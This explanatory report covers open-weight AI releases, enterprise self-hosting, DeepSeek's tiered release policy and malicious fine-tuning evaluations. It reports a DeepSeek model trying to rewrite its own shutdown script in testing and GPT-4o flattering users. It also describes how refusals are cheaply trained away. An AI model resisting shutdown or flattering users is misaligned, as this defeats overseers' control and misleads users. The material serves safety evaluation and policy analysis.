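# Open-Weight Releases of Frontier AI Models and Enterprise Self-Hosting

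## What open weights are and how businesses run them

Once trained, the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large sets of numbers called weights. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and anyone can download, run and change them. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access as a service. Businesses use both kinds. As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight models trail them by some months.

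Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hosting companies can offer the model, businesses can run it, and other people can alter it and publish the results. Neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. Customers of a closed model depend on the developer's continued willingness and legal freedom to serve it, and an interruption such as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 leaves them looking for a substitute. Because customers can keep a published model, restrictions on closed models may raise demand for open-weight ones, which would put more copies and altered versions into circulation.

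### Weights, and what it takes to run them

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The trained weights are stored as a file of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters (for practical purposes, another word for weights) to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

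Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, requires the weights, a program that carries out the calculations, and chips with enough memory to hold the weights, but not the training data or the training code. The program is ordinary software, and the chips are the harder part. A small model runs on a laptop, while the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and technical skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, expects that barrier to confine misuse of the largest models mostly to well-resourced groups. Providers count and bill use in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

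Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it costs far less than the original training. A derivative model is one made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging published weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This copies ability without copying weights, so it works on closed models too.

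### Open weights are not open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but this term from software usually overstates what the developer has shared. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) recounts that the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s wanted users to be free to run, study, modify and redistribute a program. To do this, they needed its source code. An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code, because no programmer wrote out its behaviour.

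A release of weights alone leaves out the training code, the dataset, and often any full account of what the dataset contained, according to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. A detailed description is enough for data that can't be shared, so a medical model trained on patient records can still qualify. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia, OLMo and T5 among the models that passed a trial of the definition. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

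This is a small loss for a business that only wants to run and adapt a model, but a large one for an auditor tracing the source of a bias or a laboratory trying to rebuild the model. Licences matter to both groups because some restrict commercial use, but they do little to stop anyone acting in bad faith. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

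Customers of a closed model do not have access to its weights. Their software sends requests to the provider's servers through an API (application programming interface) and receives answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the provider keeps the altered weights.

### Four ways to use a model

For a business, the practical differences are in who holds which powers. "Safeguards" here means measures against misuse, either trained into the model (refusals) or applied outside it by its operator (filters, monitoring, account bans).

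| Way of using a model | Who sees the data | Who can switch the model off | Who can update it | Who applies safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model by API | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider, in training and around the model |
| Hosted open-weight use | The host | The host, on its own service only | The host | The developer in training; the host around the model |
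| Self-hosting on rented machines | The customer, on hardware the landlord owns | The customer; the landlord can end the rental | The customer | The developer in training; otherwise the customer |
| On-premise deployment | The customer | The customer, or a vendor if the contract allows it | The customer or its vendor | The developer in training; otherwise the customer or its vendor |

Providers of closed models look at customers' data partly for safety. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. In August 2026, Anthropic went further and required businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30-day retention. It argued that it could not otherwise catch attacks spread over many requests, and conceded that customers would dislike the rule. OpenAI responded with a test system that sends OpenAI only a narrow warning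 signal and can leave the data on the customer's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

A business that uses an open-weight model through a hosting service is not self-hosting, though such use is often counted that way, because it still sends its data to another company's servers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers such hosting through a service called Bedrock. In February 2026 it added six open-weight models in one day, all from Chinese developers, according to *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). AWS copies each model into accounts that it alone operates, and its *Data protection* page says the developers cannot access those accounts or see prompts or logs. This addresses a customer's worry about sending data to DeepSeek, but AWS still operates the service. Under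 the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may run automated checks for misuse and suspend customers who break the rules or fail to answer its questions. Under the same terms, how much data AWS keeps depends on the model. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. It also keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

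A host can also withdraw an open-weight model. Together AI, a hosting company, scheduled MiniMax-M3, Inkling and a large Qwen model for removal from its shared service in the first week of November 2026. According to its *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ*, support staff will in most cases not restore a withdrawn model for a single account. Microsoft set a retirement date of 31 August 2025 for the original DeepSeek-V3 on its own service. On Bedrock, requests to a model normally fail once it reaches its end-of-life date, and AWS leaves customers to rewrite their own software for a successor. Unlike users of a closed model, these customers can still use the same weights through another host or on their own machines.

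Self-hosting means that the customer runs the model instead of a provider. The customer may rent the machines. AWS, for example, offers DeepSeek's R1 family as a managed service but also lets customers run smaller R1 versions directly on rented servers, where the tools for restricting access to the managed versions don't apply. In an on-premise deployment, the machines are in the customer's own facilities, and the model can work without an internet connection. In both cases, the customer does the work a provider would otherwise do, including updates and any filtering of requests.

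Some statistics on the use of open-weight models do not measure self-hosting. Gillin cites OpenRouter's token rankings as a sign that open-weight models are popular, but OpenRouter passes requests on to dozens of providers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, but Fireworks is a hosting company, so its volume does not measure self-hosting either.

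### Why a developer cannot take weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which removed the faulty one for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found a comparable fault in that model, it could have published a corrected version and asked users to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

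Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, spot patterns of abuse or ban accounts, because the model runs on machines it has no connection to. It can ship filters with the weights, but users can leave them out. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals trained into the model, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's refusals. Patches reach only those who choose to install them, and a flaw in a popular model carries over into the products that other companies have built on it.

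A released model can only be partly revoked. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models, can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. But a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. If it waits, it loses time and perhaps market share, but it can still release them later. This explains much of the vocabulary around release decisions. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires extra safeguards or forbids a release. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, from vetted users to the public and sometimes to published weights, and can stop along the way. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.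 To estimate it, a developer compares its candidate with a reference set of models already available. Bengio and colleagues caution that under this method, a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

### What publication offers

The argument for publishing weights also rests on the developer's loss of control. A business can fine-tune an open-weight model for legal drafting, medical notes, or a minority language that a large provider has no commercial reason to serve. It can keep sensitive records in its own building. Security teams can run a model on their own infrastructure to look for software flaws, without depending on a handful of closed providers.

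Open weights also help researchers, because some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which an ordinary API does not provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights also lower the cost of entering the market, since a new company can build on an existing model instead of training its own. The monetary value of these benefits is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open-source software and open science.

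Bengio and colleagues say the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without the limit on capability, even though their framework is about the most capable open-weight models, for which that limit matters.

### From early releases to December 2026

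OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then released no others for six years. Meta became the main Western source in February 2023, when it released LLaMA under a licence that barred commercial use. Chinese developers took the lead from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of tests. By August 2025 an Alibaba Qwen model ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. OpenAI released open weights again that month, with gpt-oss. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua report in Guangming Online, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, more than any other country's models. Downloads are a loose guide to use, but Cloutier and colleagues believe use has changed too. In their view,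 almost nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models vary with the method. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored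 323 and was 177 days behind.

Raschka's figures for this gap on the day of release show no steady trend, although many accounts describe it as closing. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. Open-weight developers have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier without overtaking it. The true gap may be larger, because the index covers only models the public can use, and the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

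## How developers decide whether to publish weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that made R1, published a policy stating when it will withhold a model's weights. Until then it had customarily published the weights of its main models. Under the new policy, DeepSeek compares each candidate with the models other developers already offer, and the better the candidate does, the more DeepSeek has to establish before it publishes the weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead start from the harm a model could enable, measured against a fixed baseline.

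The document is a 12-page summary of an internal policy. DeepSeek had removed it from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which was based on copies that users had saved. On 5 December, Antipov's *Даже DeepSeek испугалась собственных нейросетей. Самые мощные могут больше не увидеть свет* (2026) linked to a 14-page file at a different DeepSeek address and described the same risk areas and tiers.

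### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek tests models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The second area covers any help that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to design, obtain or use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large populations or highly influential decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals among the behaviours DeepSeek includes under loss of control.

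In each area the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on how people access the model, so DeepSeek approves the API service and the weights separately, and a model can be approved for only one of them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that when Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent of the time with them. Because downloaded weights come without those safeguards, DeepSeek has to test every open-weight candidate with them switched off.

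DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and with a frontier set, the leading models that developers offer only through controlled access such as an API. It compares them separately in each risk area rather than by overall ranking, because a model that is mediocre in general could still be the best available at breaking into computer systems. The result places the candidate in one of three tiers for that area.

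| Tier | Position in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the routine assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier set | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply mitigations, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier set | Show through a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record it internally, and get the committee's approval |

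A single L3 rating triggers the strictest rule. At L2, DeepSeek has to favour mitigations that still work after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). This rules out mitigations that run on DeepSeek's servers and leaves those built into the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, whatever other developers have released. DeepSeek has five red lines across the four areas, based on version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each describes a situation by where the model runs, who or what would cause the harm, and what the model would enable them to do. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after mitigation.

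DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than a numerical threshold to decide whether the margin is sufficient, and it does not commit to publishing the full analysis. Its model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, must name the risks it assessed and give its reasons for publishing. An outsider could therefore read why DeepSeek released an L3 model but could not check whether the margin was sufficient.

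The approval comes from DeepSeek's new ethics committee, which has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the teams they come from: management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations. Several of these teams have an interest in releasing a model. The committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who run safety evaluations to be independent of those who manage releases, which offers some protection, though they all still work for the same company.

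If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It can also withhold the weights but offer the model through its own service, if the model passes a separate assessment for that service.

After DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it can only monitor public reports and research and take complaints through a contact channel. It also lists its licence and acceptable-use terms as mitigations, but these add little because it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

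### Three candidates and a moving bar

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack ability, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has three candidates for release. A candidate that scores 55 is in tier L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after the routine assessment. One that scores 65 is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. One that scores 82 is in L3, so its weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document a safety margin.

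B is the best open-weight score, F is the best closed score, and s is the candidate's score. The candidate is L1 if s < B, L2 if B ≤ s < F, and L3 if s ≥ F. When a developer publishes the candidate, B becomes the larger of B and s.

Now suppose the committee approves the 65 and DeepSeek publishes it. The open-weight bar rises from 60 to 65.

| Candidate's score | Tier before the 65 is public | Tier after the 65 is public |
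|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | L1 |
| 62 | L2 | L1 |
| 70 | L2 | L2 |
| 82 | L3 | L3 |

DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to publish the model that scores 62, even though the model is as dangerous as it was the day before.

The upper threshold also moves. If a closed developer launches a model that scores 90, the model that scored 82 drops from L3 to L2. DeepSeek would still have to analyse the red lines, apply mitigations and persuade its committee, but the requirement for a documented margin would no longer apply. For a company some months behind the frontier, part of the L3 rule therefore works as a delay, because the company can hold the weights until a closed competitor moves ahead.

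Red lines are meant to stop this drift. Real red lines describe situations rather than test scores, but this example uses a score of 75. DeepSeek can't publish the model that scores 82, while the one that scores 70 is five points below the line. Then another company publishes a model that scores 78, with no safety analysis, and DeepSeek's next candidate scores 76. The candidate is over the red line, but it is classed as L1 because a stronger open-weight model exists, and the tier rules require a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. DeepSeek's most demanding check would therefore not apply automatically once another company had published a model over the line, though DeepSeek could still refuse to publish after the routine assessment, since its policy bars any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

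### The case for marginal risk, and the case against

The marginal-risk argument for publishing weights is that an attacker who can already download a more capable model gains little from a less capable one. Withholding the less capable model would not stop that attacker, but it would deny the model to legitimate users. DeepSeek makes a version of this argument in its policy, crediting open weights with helping defenders and reducing dependence on any single provider. Marginal risk is also easier to assess than absolute risk, because evaluators can quickly run two models through the same test, while nobody can say with much confidence how likely a given model is to contribute to a biological attack.

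Even if one accepts the comparison, it can miss part of the added risk, because a score measures what a model can do and not what it costs to run. Suppose the model that scores 60 needs a rack of expensive servers and the model that scores 55 runs on a laptop. Publishing the second model would give nearly the same ability to many people who could never have run the first, but its score would still make it L1.

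Bengio and colleagues raise the best-known objection, which is that small increases add up. In the example, four developers could take the open-weight score from 60 to 79 in steps of about five points, and each could accurately describe its own contribution as small. DeepSeek's tiers would not reflect the total increase, because each of those models is L2, and so is a single model that jumps from 60 to 79. The frontier also rises over time, so a developer that always stays just behind it could keep publishing more capable models without ever reaching L3.

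Another objection is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. B is a maximum over all published models, so one release can raise it, and it doesn't come down because nobody can recall published weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. If six of them test thoroughly and the seventh does not, the seventh's model still becomes the reference for the other six. Developers also have a reason to let someone else publish first, because the second to publish at a given level has less to prove.

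DeepSeek addresses the accumulation problem by having its assessors record, for each hazard, the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution and the cumulative contribution. The last entry makes them consider the total added risk as well as the latest increase. But DeepSeek publishes no limit on cumulative contribution, so recording it doesn't block a release by itself. The red lines do set a limit, and they would address the problem more fully if DeepSeek also applied them to L1 models whenever the reference model is near or over a line.

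That change would not settle the hardest case. If a model that scores 78 is already on thousands of hard drives, refusing to publish one that scores 76 prevents little harm and still deprives defenders of a tool. The marginal argument is most persuasive here. It is a much weaker reason to publish the higher-scoring model in the first place, although developers often justify doing so by saying that "someone else will do it soon."

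### Fixed thresholds at other developers

Most large Western developers set capability thresholds tied to a harm rather than to a competitor. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a planned deployment.

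A threshold that refers to extra help is only partly fixed, because extra help is always relative to something. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons show how these comparisons differ.

| Developer | What the threshold describes | What the developer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Additional expected harm at severe scale from actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
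| Meta | "Uniquely" enabling a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Other means of reaching the same result |
| Microsoft | Meaningful uplift to experts or people with some training | At the lowest level, information already public |
| DeepSeek | Matching the best open-weight or closed models, then nearing a red line | Current models first, then a fixed line |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so later releases don't change it. If ten open-weight models already help novices make a known pathogen, an eleventh that does the same still crosses the threshold. The same is true of Google DeepMind's baseline, which excludes generative AI altogether. The drawback is that such thresholds can apply to models that add almost nothing to what people can already download, and to more of these models over time.

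OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. One careless competitor can therefore also cause a fixed threshold to be loosened, but only if OpenAI openly decides to do so, whereas DeepSeek's threshold changes without anyone deciding to change it.

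Meta's wording is closer to DeepSeek's than it first appears, because a new model can't "uniquely" enable a scenario that a published model already enables. Meta stops development at critical risk if it can't mitigate the danger, withholds release at high risk, and releases with mitigations at moderate risk. All three decisions depend on what a model uniquely enables, so the baseline for each shifts as more capable models are published.

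A fixed threshold is much stricter for published weights than for an API, even when the developer's policy has no special clause for them. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It can meet that condition for a closed model with safeguards on its own servers, but with published weights it can rely only on protections that still work after other people modify the model, which is why it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes itself before releasing it.

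METR found no capability thresholds for three developers, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, all of which publish weights for some of their models. NVIDIA bases a model's risk category on its capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. Intended use is a reasonable criterion for a product the developer controls, but it is of little help in assessing a model that strangers can download and put to other uses. Cohere concentrates more on specific harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, than on catastrophe.

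The policies also differ in which dangers they cover. Meta's thresholds cover cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI adds AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek both include harmful manipulation and misalignment, though DeepSeek uses somewhat different names. An open-weight model that is exceptionally good at mass persuasion could therefore fall into DeepSeek's L3 without meeting any threshold in Meta's framework.

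These frameworks are the versions in force at the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates OpenAI's to April 2025, Meta's to July and Google DeepMind's to September. The developers wrote them voluntarily and can rewrite them, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. They matter beyond the companies because legislators increasingly use them as a source and a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

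Some Chinese developers are trying an option between publishing a model unchanged and withholding it. Alibaba and Tencent have both announced that they will reduce the cyberattack ability of their advanced models to lower the risk of releasing the weights, 观察者网 reports. If this works, developers can keep releasing weights without the dangerous capability. But the skills needed to find and fix a software flaw overlap heavily with those needed to find and exploit one, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the ability back in.

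### What the gap between open and closed models does to the tiers

In a system like DeepSeek's, L2 covers the range between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. In early December 2026, that range was 31 points on the general index that Raschka uses, from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2. If DeepSeek judged models by general ability, it could publish any model weaker than K3.1 Pro as L1 and would need a documented margin for any model that matched or exceeded Fable 5.2.

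DeepSeek's policy becomes stricter as the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier narrows. When the gap is wide, a model can set a new open-weight record and still be well within L2, but when the gap is narrow, a modest improvement takes a model from L1 to L3.

L3 would have applied to hardly any of the leading open-weight models, because the frontier has kept moving and they have stayed behind it on general ability. On this record L3 would seldom apply, although it is the tier that has attracted most of the attention and prompted developers to ask whether DeepSeek is giving up on open weights.

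Two things could change that. First, DeepSeek rates models by risk area, and a general index can obscure a strong result in one area. An open-weight model that trails overall could match the frontier in cyberattacks, particularly if its developer concentrated on coding. Second, the tiers depend on differences in ability, which are awkward to measure by a lag in days because three months of progress can bring a large or small difference.

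DeepSeek also measures closed models less accurately than its own. It can test its own candidate with the safeguards off, but it reaches a competitor's model through an API that refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure on a test of dangerous ability. Unless DeepSeek corrects for this, it will underestimate F and place some of its own models in L3 that belong in L2. Models that competitors have built but not released would also raise F, but DeepSeek can't count them because it has no access to them. Both errors make the policy more cautious than it would be with perfect measurement.

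A low estimate of B has the same cautious effect but is harder to justify, because evaluators can download the open-weight reference models and test them without a provider's safeguards. The remaining uncertainty comes from the tests. If repeated runs of the same model vary by a few points, a candidate that scores 62 against a reference of 60 could fall on either side of the threshold, and DeepSeek leaves such cases to its experts.

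### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Withholding weights can protect both the public and a developer's sales. If DeepSeek doesn't publish an L3 model's weights but offers the model through its API, only DeepSeek can sell access to it. The policy doesn't show that DeepSeek wants this, and it restates the company's commitment to open weights at the start. But DeepSeek would make the same announcement whether its reasons were safety or commercial, and it may not publish the margin analysis that could distinguish the two. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts more generally whether companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves once these conflict with business interests. DeepSeek's business interests could favor either withholding or publishing, since it has also built its reputation on publishing weights.

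It is hard to tell why Meta changed course. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models partly on commercial grounds. He said Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. A year later, writing about superintelligence, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, but did not release its weights.

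Zuckerberg's stated reason was safety, and he may have been sincere, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Publishing the weights of Llama made sense when Meta wanted cheap, widely used tools and had no model business to protect. Once it was spending heavily to build the best model, it had an obvious reason not to give competitors a copy. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Meta could point to a threshold in its own framework that the model would have crossed as an open-weight release.

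Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model near the frontier, and followed it within months with the stronger K3.1 Pro. K3's weights were public by 12 November, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which relied on them. METR's December 2025 comparison listed twelve developers with published safety policies, and Moonshot was not among them. If general ability is any guide to ability in the risk areas, Moonshot's models now set the level below which DeepSeek can publish with only a routine assessment. A DeepSeek model that would have been rated L2 before K3.1 Pro launched may now be rated L1, whatever testing Moonshot did.

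Publishing weights makes more obvious commercial sense for a challenger than for a leader. A company with little name recognition abroad can win users quickly by giving its weights away, then try to earn money from hosting, support or larger models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that Chinese developers were trying various strategies to turn adoption into revenue, with unclear long-term prospects. They also found that government support had played a substantial part in China's open-weight development and might not continue. If revenue falls short or government support ends, Chinese developers could start withholding their best weights for reasons unrelated to risk.

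Publishing weights can also reveal information that a developer would rather keep private. Unemployment Labs examined numerical patterns in the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, and found evidence that the companies had used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts for export to China. DeepSeek lists outside scrutiny among the benefits of open weights, but scrutiny of this kind gives these companies a reason for secrecy that is unrelated to safety or sales.

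## Testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

Before a developer compares a candidate with a reference set, it has to choose which version of the candidate to test. Testing the version served through an API can make an open-weight model look much safer than it is, because people who download the weights can remove the filters and refusals.

Training a model to stop refusing is cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, found that refusals can also hide a good deal of a model's ability. Human experts score about 20 percent on one of the study's sets of questions about creating biological threats. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to release scored 0 because it refused to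 answer. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

### The procedure

OpenAI's researchers modified the model as a capable attacker would, then measured the result. OpenAI calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The test has four steps.

1. Train away the refusals, and check on ordinary benchmarks that the model has not lost ability along the way. A damaged model would score badly and look safer than it is.
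2. Train the compliant version further in the dangerous field, with the data, tools and computing budget that a serious attacker could obtain.
3. Measure its ability on tasks kept out of the training, with the tools available.
4. Compare the scores with those of the reference set, and with human experts where such scores exist.

A version that simply complies with harmful requests represents what an ordinary wrongdoer would have after spending a little money. The further training covers the possibility that a group with money and expertise might make the model better at the dangerous task than its developer did.

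Ideally, evaluators would treat every model in the reference set the same way, but doing so multiplies the cost and requires the provider's help for closed models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could have matched in 2025. The compliant version refused almost no requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks.

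For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. It then compared the retrained model with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its High threshold. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

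The cyberattack training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security.

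OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, and it published the weights.

OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. That is safer than understating the danger, which the comparison with o3 could have done. If a determined attacker could train gpt-oss more effectively than OpenAI did, the model's maximum capability was higher than its scores.

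### Inkling and Beam

Thinking Machines, an American company, tested two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing their weights. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests of what the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether they could put that knowledge to use. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. They found no capability that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models.

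The company also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. These variants gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines publishes no scores, so outsiders cannot see how close the comparison was. It also does not describe any further training in a dangerous field. The result is therefore good evidence about what a user could get by removing the refusals, but weak evidence about what a group could get by spending a million dollars to improve the model.

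Thinking Machines considered a risk that comparing scores alone can miss: that Inkling's handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier "important but not sufficient".

Reflection, another American developer, also compared its model Beam with other open models in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's cyberattack ability as "Limited". It places Beam ahead of all other Western open-source models but behind the leading open-source models, which must therefore come from elsewhere. Reflection also tested how well Beam follows the company's safety policies, using conversations that cover 15 kinds of harm and range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Those results are useful to a business that runs Beam as published, but much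 less informative about a retrained version.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813, a version of its flagship model, on 13 August 2026 and paid Concordia AI to assess it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November, too late to affect the release. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. It says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings and that the two agreed the fee in advance.

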